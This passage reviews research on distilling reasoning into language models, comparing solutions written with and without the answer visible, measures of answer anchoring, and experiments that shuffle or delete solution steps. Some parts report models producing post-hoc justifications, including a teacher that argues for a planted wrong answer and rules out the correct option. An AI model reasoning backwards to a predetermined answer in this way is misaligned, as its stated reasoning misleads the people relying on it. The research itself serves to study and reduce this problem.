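A pipeline of this kind checks only the final answer. A model that can see 31 in its prompt will almost always finish with 31, regardless of the quality of its steps, so nearly all its solutions pass. Zelikman and colleagues gave examples of solutions that passed without explaining anything. In one pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, that its chosen option has this property, and that the option is therefore correct. The problem also occurs without hints. Jiang and colleagues found that a distilled medical model made more faulty steps than the original model even on questions that both answered correctly.

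Researchers often describe the problem with hints as a mismatch between two distributions. The student has to draw its reasoning from P(r | q), while the writer drew from P(r | q, a). This is right in spirit but slightly misleading. Suppose a model writes without seeing the answer, and a filter keeps only the solutions that end correctly. By Bayes' rule, the solutions that remain follow

P(r | q, a) = P(r | q) · P(a | q, r) / P(a | q)

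so they are conditioned on the answer too. The real difference is in how the writer chose each token. In answer-blind generation, it chose from the question and the text so far, which is all the student will have. In answer-visible generation, it could also use the answer in its prompt, and the resulting text needn't resemble anything that blind writing and filtering would produce.

### The same problems with and without the answer

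*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from training on such solutions. The researchers used Qwen3-8B both to write the solutions and as the model to be trained. For each mathematics problem, it wrote two solutions given only the problem (answer-blind) and two given the correct answer as well, with a request for reasoning that reaches it (answer-visible). A program checked the final answers, and the researchers kept the first correct solution of each kind. This left 935 problems with correct solutions of both kinds. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind solutions and another on the answer-visible ones, using identical settings, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

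The table gives the average accuracy in percent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, Minerva has graduate-level science and engineering problems, and AIME is a much harder competition for school students. The losses are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-visible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
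| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training. Training on its own answer-blind solutions therefore left its score almost unchanged, and nearly the whole gap is damage from the answer-visible ones. The damage tends to grow with difficulty. Within MATH-500, there was no loss on the easiest level, a loss of about 14 points on the next, and a loss of 19 to 21 points on the two hardest. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the damage, since the loss was smaller on Minerva than on MATH-500, although both students scored far lower on Minerva.

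The answer-visible solutions were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so the student might have learned to reason too briefly. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its answer-visible counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained a student on the shortened solutions. That student scored 95.0%, so length doesn't explain the loss.

The answer-visible student wrote longer traces than the answer-blind student, averaging 17,882 characters on MATH-500 against 13,884. It sometimes failed to finish, and it gave no usable answer on 7.4% of the problems, against 0.4% for the other student. On the problems where both students gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to find an unknown answer, and so wrote at length without getting closer to one.

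### Naming the answer early

If a writer argues towards an answer it already has, it may mention that answer sooner than a writer who has to find it. Lee and colleagues measured this with the answer-first rate. Let pos(c) be the place in a solution c where the final answer first appears, as a fraction of the length of the reasoning. For a set of solutions C, the answer-first rate is

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

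where the bracketed term counts 1 if the answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning and 0 otherwise. The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind training solutions and 47.4% for the answer-visible ones. With a stricter cutoff, the first 5% of the reasoning, the figures were 13.3% and 41.9%.

Solutions written without seeing the answer also sometimes name it early, and how often they do depends on the problem. They did so for 48.9% of the problems where the solution written with the answer visible named it early, and for 6.0% of the other problems.

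The habit carried over to the students. On MATH-500, with no answers in the prompt, the eventual answer appeared early in 36.5% of the answer-blind student's traces and 48.7% of the answer-visible student's, compared with 38.7% for the untrained model. On 387 problems that all three models solved, the gap between the students was still 9.4 points, so it isn't just a result of their getting different problems right.

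Part of that gap comes from measuring position as a fraction of trace length. The answer-visible student writes longer traces, so the first fifth of a trace covers more text and is more likely to include the answer. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap on the matched problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points, so the change in habit is small on problems that the student can solve.

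The effect may be larger on problems the student gets wrong. The answer-visible student named the final answer early in 74.2% of its 62 wrong traces, compared with 44.7% of its correct ones. It may have gone wrong because it committed to an answer too soon, or it may have guessed early because the problems were too hard for it, and these counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A student that names an answer early may be making a guess and using the rest of the trace to test it. The answer-first rate can't rule this out because it measures only the text. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether their students' answers causally depended on the reasoning, for example by cutting traces short, planting errors in them or asking for an answer before the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that answer-visible solutions make a student less accurate and somewhat quicker to name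 an answer, but not that the student's answers depend less on its reasoning.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the writers. It replaced the correct answer in a teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. The teacher then ended at the planted answer four to five times as often as teachers with no answer in the prompt, which could match it only by coincidence. In one case, the correct option was C but the prompt gave A, and the teacher argued that A was correct and that this ruled out the other options. A writer like this follows the answer in its prompt even when the problem implies a different one. The students in this study learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of from finished solutions, but the teacher's habit would affect either kind of training.

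### The answer or the instruction

The answer-visible prompt both showed the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues left the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. One version told the writer to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. Two neutral versions, which they call final-check and out-of-band, didn't ask the writer to argue towards the answer.

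| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Loss against answer-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Reason towards the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive first | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Final-check | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Out-of-band | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the damage therefore came from the instruction to reach the answer. The answer-first rate moved in the same direction, and was 36.0% for the derive-first solutions, between the rates for the original two sets.

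The losses for the neutral instructions may be a little too low. Those runs used a memory-saving variant of the training procedure, and an answer-blind run with the same variant scored 96.2%. Measured against that single run, the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points. Even so, a developer who can't avoid showing the answer can prevent most of the harm by rewording the prompt.

### Which solutions do the damage

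Lee and colleagues next tested whether the harm came from the solutions that name the answer early. They split the 935 answer-visible solutions into 438 that name it early and 497 that don't, and trained a student model on each group. The student trained on the first group scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2%.

That comparison alone isn't fair, since the two groups contain different problems. If the early group's problems were easier, they might have taught the student less regardless of how the solutions were written. The researchers therefore trained two more students on the answer-blind solutions to the same two groups of problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems accounts for 0.8 points. Subtracting this gives

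(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 22.0 − 0.8 = 21.2

This calculation is called a difference-in-differences. At two other seeds, the gaps between the early and late groups were 13.2 and 18.0 points. Subtracting 0.8 from each gives 12.4 and 17.2, and the three results average 16.9, the figure Lee and colleagues report. They appear to have used the answer-blind scores from one seed for all three, so 16.9 is less certain than it would be with three full repetitions. Still, the effect was large at every seed. Length can't explain it, because the solutions that named the answer early were longer, at 21,400 characters against 18,300.

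Solutions that name the answer early might share some other fault, so the researchers also edited them. From each of the 438 solutions they removed the one line where the answer first appeared, typically about 300 characters or 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited solutions scored 88.8%, up from 64.2% with the unedited ones. This recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points that separated the early group from its answer-blind counterpart. The 64.2% was the lowest of three runs (the others scored 66.0% and 71.8%), so the usual recovery may be smaller.

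This is the paper's most informative result about layout. The edited solutions kept almost everything the model had written after being shown the answer, but most of the harm was gone. The harm seems to have come more from putting the answer near the start than from working backwards. Solutions that give the answer early, like the pencil solution that opens with 31, train the student to guess it from the question alone. On a hard problem the guess will often be wrong, and the student then has to continue from it. Stating the answer first did little or no harm on short common-sense questions.

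About five points of the loss remained after the edit, and the student trained on the late group was still 8.6 points behind its answer-blind counterpart. Filtering out solutions that give the answer early would therefore help, but wouldn't make answer-visible solutions as good as answer-blind ones.

### Missing doubts

A model that sees the answer may also show less uncertainty in its solutions. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". On 100 fairly hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used about 183 of these words per response when it worked alone. When it could see a complete solution, including the reasoning, it used about 9, and its responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

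They then fine-tuned the same model on either 800 responses written without help or 800 written with the solution in view. After training on the responses written without help, it scored 90.9% on MATH-500 and 51.0% on AIME 2024, close to its original 92.2% and 54.8%. After training on those written with the solution in view, it scored 65.5% and 20.2%. Every response in both sets had the right answer, so a correctness filter would have kept them all.

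Kim and colleagues argue that a writer who can see the solution has no reason to express doubt, so the student doesn't learn to notice when it may be on the wrong track. They tested this by penalizing uncertainty words during reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, though by less than when the model learned from a teacher that could see the solution. But the penalty also shortened the responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less. Lee and colleagues' length control doesn't resolve this, because they shortened solutions by about a quarter, while the responses here differed in length by a factor of six.

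Kim and colleagues also showed the writer only the final write-up of the solution, without the long reasoning behind it. The write-up evidently helped, since the writer solved 78% of the problems instead of 30%. But it still wrote about 12,000 tokens with 160 uncertainty words, almost as many as when it worked alone. The prompt, much like a neutral instruction, asked it only to solve the question correctly. Under that prompt, seeing the write-up didn't turn its reasoning into a short justification, which supports the finding about instructions.

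### Other models, code and multiple-choice questions

Lee and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with seven other models, each trained on its own solutions. The table shows how many percentage points the visible answer added to the answer-first rate of the training solutions, and how the students then did on MATH-500.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Answer-blind (%) | Answer-visible (%) | Loss |
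|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The rise and the loss have a correlation of 0.96. A developer can therefore use the rise to predict the loss before training anything, by measuring it on a small sample of solutions. For four of the models, the researchers recorded a prediction before they had the students' results. They predicted a loss of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. Their largest error was for Qwen3-1.7B, where they predicted 24.4 and observed 29.8.

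Eight models is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The rule also could not be tested on the most extreme case, Phi-4-reasoning. For its rise of 45.5 points, the rule implied a loss of 47.4, but both students' accuracy fell below 5% and the researchers left the model out. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also provides little evidence, because even answer-blind training lowered its accuracy, from 77.8% to 65.8%.

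Fine-tuning on answer-visible solutions doesn't always make a model worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with them, though it reached 89.7% with answer-blind ones. Some of this improvement may come from the test conditions, since Kim and colleagues measured 92.2% for the same model on the same problems before fine-tuning.

The damage also occurred when a different model had written the solutions. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when trained on solutions from Llama-Nemotron-8B and 10.2 when trained on solutions from GLM-Z1-9B. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points when trained on solutions from Qwen3-8B, but that average is not very reliable because one run lost 16.8 points, another gained 0.2 and the third lost 4.0.

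Many pipelines, like STaR, show the model the answer only after it has failed to solve a problem on its own, and few show it for every problem. When Lee and colleagues imitated this, 45.8% of the training solutions for Qwen3-8B were answer-visible. The student scored 91.2%, against 95.2% for one trained only on the answer-blind solutions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 27.6% answer-visible solutions, the score fell by 1.5 points. Both drops are smaller than the share of answer-visible solutions would suggest, perhaps because the added problems also taught the student something new. Still, adding those problems lowered the score overall in both cases, whereas it had helped GPT-J in 2022, which could solve few problems on its own and had much more to gain.

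In programming, the visible answer was a reference program, and a solution counted as correct if its code passed the tests. Training on 379 matched solutions gave a pass rate on the MBPP+ benchmark of 68.3% when the solutions were answer-blind and 58.8% when they were answer-visible. The gap was about the same on HumanEval+, another set of programming tasks, but only 1.6 times its standard error. The writers clearly used the reference, since 92.1% of the answer-visible solutions contained a piece of it word for word in their reasoning, compared with 12.2% of the answer-blind solutions, which matched it by chance.

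Training on answer-visible solutions did no clear harm on multiple-choice tests. In the main experiment, the answer-blind and answer-visible students scored 37.6% and 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond, and 54.8% and 54.0% on the knowledge test MMLU. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks where the model has to derive its answer. But these students had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that a bad habit learned there didn't lower their multiple-choice scores. Training on answer-visible solutions to multiple-choice questions could still be harmful.

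### Three measures of dependence on the answer

The answer-first rate works only when the answer is short enough to spot in the text. For a request such as advice on a difficult conversation, the answer is a whole response, and the reasoning can depend on it without quoting it. For such cases, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose three measures of what they call anchoring. Here r is the reasoning, q is the question and a is the response the writer saw.

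Lexical anchoring measures how much of the response's wording appears in the reasoning:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(n_r(w), n_a(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_a(w)

The sums run over the content words w of the response that aren't in the question. The counts n_r(w) and n_a(w) are the number of times w occurs in the reasoning and in the response. The weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. The score is 1 if the reasoning contains each of these words as often as the response does.

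Trajectory anchoring measures how much the response helps to predict the next token of the reasoning:

A_traj = (1/|r|) Σₜ [H(q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − H(q, a, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)]

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, given the text in brackets. Suppose the model gives eight tokens equal probability without the response, and two tokens equal probability with it. The entropy drops from 3 bits to 1, so this position contributes 2 bits. Peng and colleagues measured the drop at five points in each trace to save computation.

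Probabilistic anchoring goes in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the response:

A_prob = [ℓ(a | q, r) − ℓ(a | q)] / [−ℓ(a | q)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, with logarithms to base 2, and scores outside the range from 0 to 1 move to the nearer end. Suppose the answer to the pencil problem is a single token, with a probability of 1/16 before the reasoning and 1/2 after it. The logarithms are −4 and −1, so the score is 3/4.

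Good reasoning can also produce a high score on this last measure. Sound reasoning about the pencils should make 31 more probable, and a perfect derivation would score close to 1. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning will raise the score somewhat, and treat only unusually high values as a warning. This approach is easier to defend for open-ended requests, where sound reasoning can lead to many different responses, than for arithmetic.

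### Telling the writer to hide the answer

A natural remedy is to show the model the answer but forbid it to reveal that answer in its reasoning. Peng and colleagues took requests that people had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site, paired them with polished responses, and had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write reasoning for each pair. One prompt placed no restrictions on the reasoning. Another told the model three times not to state or hint at the solution in its explanation. A harsher version also threatened severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The remaining method, described below, had the model write a plan first.

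The table's scores range from 0 to 100, where 0 is roughly the level of reasoning written without the response and 50 is the middle of the four methods.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared wording, but the response now helped more in predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. To avoid giving an answer away, a model may have to keep track of it constantly. The researchers haven't looked for this tracking inside the model and leave those experiments to future work.

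The increase is also not robust. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and to 50.4 with the threats. An earlier version of the work used a different measure of how the reasoning unfolds. After recalibration, that measure showed no increase when the writer was given the plain order to hide the answer, and the researchers dropped it because it depended too much on text length. When two other models judged how far 500 traces depended on the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the traces that hid it very slightly worse than the unrestricted ones, and GPT-5.4 rated them slightly better. It's safer to conclude that telling a writer to hide the answer doesn't make its reasoning independent of the answer than to conclude that it strengthens the dependence.

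### Writing a plan first

Peng and colleagues propose that the writer first produce a skeleton, a numbered plan that gives the purpose of each step but not its result. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or evaluation. For the pencil problem, a skeleton might read: work out what the question asks for; multiply the boxes by the pencils in each; subtract the pencils given away; check the result. The writer then follows this plan to write the full reasoning. It can see the answer at both stages, but the plan gives it something else to follow.

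This lowered all three anchoring scores. A more direct test gave a weaker result. The researchers replaced the visible response with a different one, had the model rewrite the reasoning, and measured how much the text changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording changed by 0.812 without restrictions and 0.799 with a skeleton, and the content words changed by 0.903 and 0.856, respectively. Reasoning written from a skeleton still depends heavily on the response the model sees.

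To see what students learn from such reasoning, they had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, use each method to write reasoning for 100,000 requests. In another version, they first fine-tuned Qwen3-235B to produce good skeletons. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the student. ArenaHard contains difficult open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model follows instructions throughout a long conversation.

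| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| No restriction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide it, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton helped on every test. Hiding the answer led to small gains on ArenaHard and clear losses on MultiChallenge. These results are milder than one would expect from the white-bear account.

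The fall on AIME, from 70.0% to 33.3%, resembles the losses Lee and colleagues found, but it can't be interpreted the same way. No student in this table was trained on reasoning written without seeing the answer. The training requests contained little competition mathematics, so any training on them might have lowered the score. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems.

A smaller experiment did include reasoning written without the answer. On 16,000 requests, students trained on it scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, against 44.0 for unrestricted answer-visible reasoning, 48.2 for the skeleton and 55.1 for the skeleton with a fine-tuned writer. With a different model as the writer and judge, the scores were, in the same order, 37.8, 35.4, 39.6 and 44.0. So for open-ended requests, showing the answer lowers scores only a little, and with a skeleton it may raise them. The fine-tuned writer's larger gains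 aren't due to the skeleton alone, because that writer had extra training.

The GPQA-Diamond scores also cast some doubt on the claim that multiple-choice questions are safe. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1% here but only 41.9% in Lee and colleagues' tests. Their test conditions may have kept the model from reasoning as well as it can, in which case the scores would hardly reflect any damage to its reasoning.

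### Why some instructions work

The two papers' results on instructions seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by telling the writer to derive the solution and give the answer only at the end. Peng and colleagues told the writer to keep the answer out of its explanation and found no drop in its dependence on the answer.

The prompts asked for different things, though. Even the unrestricted prompt of Peng and colleagues told the writer to present a solution and then explain the thinking that led to it. Instructions to hide the answer kept this task and added a ban. The derive-first instruction set a different task, as does a skeleton, and the neutral instructions dropped the request to argue towards the answer. On this reading, an instruction helps when it changes what the writer is trying to produce, which a ban on mentioning the answer doesn't do.

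The papers also measured different outcomes. One reports how accurate students were on problems with a single correct answer, and the other mainly reports how well the writer's text could be predicted from a long response. The explanation in terms of tasks is still a guess, because nobody has yet measured anchoring in the derive-first solutions or trained students on mathematics solutions written under instructions to hide the answer.

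### A case where showing the answer helps

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, found that answer-visible solutions helped on questions that require a model to combine facts from several supplied passages. They trained Qwen3-8B on one set of such questions, MuSiQue, and tested it on MuSiQue and a second set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. After training on its own correct solutions, the model scored 42.6% on MuSiQue and 52.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With a procedure like STaR, which used hints for the failed questions, it scored 51.0% and 61.3%. The three other student models they tried also scored higher on both tests with the hints.

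This doesn't contradict the matched experiment in mathematics, because the hints added questions that the model had failed, which the other training set left out. The tasks also differ, since the passages contain the facts. A writer who knows the answer can look for the sentences that support it, and a student can learn to do the same with new passages, whereas a competition problem has nothing to look up and the student has to discover the steps.

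Their own method uses the answer more carefully. The student first attempts each question. If it fails, a second model receives the attempt, the passages and the correct answer, and repairs the reasoning. If it succeeds, the second model improves the reasoning without receiving the answer separately. The researchers then keep the candidate solution that makes the correct answer most probable to the untrained student. After training, the student scored 58.4% on MuSiQue and 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without the repairs, the scores were 57.7% and 62.6%, so the examples written with the answer visible helped mostly on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

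When the second model could still see the answers but wrote its reasoning without the student's attempt, the student's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell to 48.3%, below its score of 51.6% before any training.

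## Shuffling, deleting and reordering the steps

In each solution that gave its answer early, Lee and colleagues deleted the line where the answer first appeared, and their student model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. A student model learns to predict each step from the text before it, so moving a step also changes the text the model has to predict it from, even if every word of the solution stays the same.

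### Damaging long solutions on purpose

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged worked examples to find out which parts a student model needs. They started with 4,618 correct solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, had generated for hard mathematics problems. Each solution had a long block of thoughts, with attempts, doubts and backtracking, followed by a step-by-step write-up. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on intact or damaged versions of these solutions and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition problems.

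In some versions, the researchers changed the content of the steps by using solutions that had reached a wrong answer, replacing digits with random ones, or removing sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but".

| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
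| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| All "wait" and "but" sentences removed | 63.0 |

For the other versions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct divided the thoughts into steps, starting a new one wherever QwQ turned back, checked its work or changed direction. The researchers then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, but left the write-up unchanged. This table gives the average accuracy in percent by how many steps they changed.

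| Change to the steps | A third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The untrained model's four scores average 54.2, so the reported average of 56.7 seems to be an error. Measured against 54.2, training on fully shuffled steps raised the model's average slightly, while training on examples with all the steps deleted or replaced lowered it.

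The smaller gaps may be noise. One of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each problem moves the average by 0.8 points. Removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences gave 62.3%, but removing half gave 65.9%, and chance is the only obvious reason why removing fewer would do more harm. A loss of three or four points therefore means little, whether it comes from wrong answers or from shuffling a third of the steps. The losses from changing most or all of the steps are too large to dismiss as noise.

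### Structure, content and the links between steps

Randomizing every digit reduced accuracy to 2.7%, far lower than any of the structural changes did. The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", therefore overstates the case.

The sudden drop between 70% and 100% also suggests that the students were learning the content. Suppose each replacement is equally likely to be any of the ten digits. With 70% replaced, a digit in the training text is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each wrong digit has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. A student that learns these proportions will still give the right digit about five times the probability of any other. With 100% replaced, every digit has a probability of 0.1, so the student learns to treat all digits as equally likely. This is an inference from the averages, and measuring the probabilities the students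 give to each digit would test it.

Solutions with wrong answers keep much of their content too, since a long solution can go wrong at one point and be sound elsewhere.

Changing the structure of the examples also changed their content. Replacing every step can leave a geometry question paired with reasoning about combinatorics. Deleting every step leaves only the write-up, and the student trained on that wrote about 620 tokens per AIME problem instead of 13,000. Training on ordinary short solutions from a public dataset did even more harm, with an average score of 43.8%. Deleting steps may therefore lower scores because it teaches the student to be brief.

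Shuffling is a better test of order because it keeps all the text, but it still breaks the meaning. A shuffled pencil solution might read, "Giving away 5 leaves 31. Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils." The student now has to predict 31 before it has 36, so the solution is now answer-first. Shuffling a long trace will sometimes also move a step with the final answer to the front, though Li, Cao and colleagues didn't measure how often.

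The student trained on fully shuffled steps learned to imitate individual steps but not when to use them. Its AIME responses were longer than those of the student trained on intact solutions, at about 18,000 tokens, and used words like "wait" more often. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Its responses also referred to earlier calculations and cases that didn't exist.

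These results support the claim that student models learn to reason from examples in which each step follows from the ones before it, which is narrower than the subtitle's claim. Moving a step breaks the links between steps, whereas a wrong digit usually leaves them in place.

The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the students' answers depended on their thoughts. The structurally damaged examples all ended with an intact write-up, so a student trained on them could write confused thoughts and then solve the problem from scratch in the write-up.

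### Steps that a program can check

Checking every step of a long solution in ordinary language is hard. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Each problem states how some quantities depend on others, and each sentence of a solution calculates one quantity. The program checks whether each sentence uses the right inputs and correct arithmetic.

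The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Some models learned from valid solutions, and others from solutions with scrambled tokens in their opening sentences, solutions to unrelated problems, or answers alone. The table gives accuracy in percent. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
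|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Answers only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on scrambled or unrelated solutions never wrote a solution that passed the check, but the model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled solved three times as many of the 15-operation problems as the model trained on answers alone. A scrambled opening still contains the names and numbers, and the later sentences can use them. The model trained on entirely scrambled solutions solved 66.6% of the problems within the training range, fewer than the model trained on answers alone. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly found that scrambled explanations badly hurt student models that wrote the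 explanation before the answer.

The model trained on unrelated solutions answered 82% of problems correctly while writing about quantities from other problems. Most of the problems it solved were short, and it did worse than the model that wrote no solution, so the text evidently didn't help, and the model worked out its answers from the question. A model can therefore stop depending on its reasoning without starting to rationalize a choice it has already made, since nothing in this text argued for the answer.

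Training only on valid solutions didn't guarantee valid output either. Invalid solutions accompanied 0.5% of the correct answers to 15-operation problems and 31.6% of those to 23-operation problems. About half of those invalid solutions had correct form and arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing them with the problem.

The models also learned which steps to include from their training solutions. A model trained on solutions that worked out only the necessary quantities included no unnecessary steps in 99.9% of its solutions to 15-operation problems, compared with 40% for a model trained on solutions that worked out everything in the problem. In another test, the researchers kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity. The share of correctly answered 20-operation problems in which the model trained on minimal solutions added unnecessary steps then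 rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and nearly all of these steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model was partly following a familiar path through the problem instead of working out what the question needed.

### Reading an answer needs less order than writing a solution

Shuffling a finished trace does much less harm. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models solve problems, shuffled the lines of each trace, and gave it back to the same model with the words "Thus, the answer is". On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78.0% with or without shuffling, GPT-OSS-120B went from 91.3% to 90.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 88.7% to 89.7%. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero.

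The paper states that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point in every subject, but its programming results contradict this. OLMo dropped from 55.9% to 46.3% and GPT-OSS from 50.3% to 43.4%. A program is a long answer, and reassembling it from shuffled lines takes more work than finding a number.

A model reading a shuffled mathematics trace only has to find the answer, which is still there. A student trained on shuffled solutions has to write the trace itself, working out each step from what it has written so far, and that is much harder when the steps it learned from were out of order. Shuffling is also a limited test of whether an answer causally depends on the trace, because a model that gives the same answer after its trace is shuffled may still have read the answer from the shuffled version. OLMo tolerated shuffled lines equally well before its instruction training,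 so this tolerance didn't come from fine-tuning on worked examples.

### Textbook order and discovery order

The steps of a solution can also have several logically valid orders. *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training* (An, Imani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual order of a textbook proof is poor for learning, because it is designed for checking the proof and hides how anyone found it. Here is a proof, adapted from the paper's, that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive.

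| | Textbook order | Discovery order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² + 4x + 5 = x² + 4x + 4 + 1 | A square is never negative, so look for a square plus a positive number |
| 2 | This equals (x + 2)² + 1 | (x + 2)² + 1 has this form |
| 3 | A square is never negative, so the expression is at least 1 | Expanding it gives x² + 4x + 4 + 1, which is x² + 4x + 5 |

In the textbook version, each line follows from the one before, but a reader can't see the reason for splitting 5 into 4 and 1 until the square appears. A student model has to predict that split from the question alone. In the discovery version, the plan to find a square comes first and makes the rest easier to predict. An and colleagues propose a general rule that each step should come after whatever makes it predictable. They found nine proofs with a delayed insight in the first two chapters of a graduate real analysis textbook, or 17.3%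 of the nontrivial proofs there by their count.

They give two reasons why a bad order should hurt. A student model learning to predict a step can't use a hint that comes later in the text. It may also waste training on predicting later steps from earlier ones that don't help.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to multiply four-digit numbers, such as 2198 × 1589, by splitting each number into thousands, hundreds, tens and units, multiplying the parts and adding up the results. They created a million training problems and wrote the solutions in different orders. One version gave the steps in their natural order and then the answer. Another reversed the steps but kept the answer last, and a third gave the answer first and then the reversed steps. The models were Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B and a copy of Gemma-2B with random initial weights.

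All three student models learned fastest from the natural order. When the steps were reversed but still came before the answer, the models solved only a few test problems, and only late in training. When the answer came first, they solved none. This is much stronger evidence against the answer-first layout for multi-step problems than the 2024 results of Chen, Zhou and colleagues on GSM8K. The failure isn't surprising, since a small model can't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

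The natural order also helped when the researchers supplied all the correct steps and asked only for the final answer, so the advantage can't be due only to early mistakes spoiling later steps. Gemma-2B learned the natural order more slowly after 50,000 training steps on reversed solutions than it did without that training.

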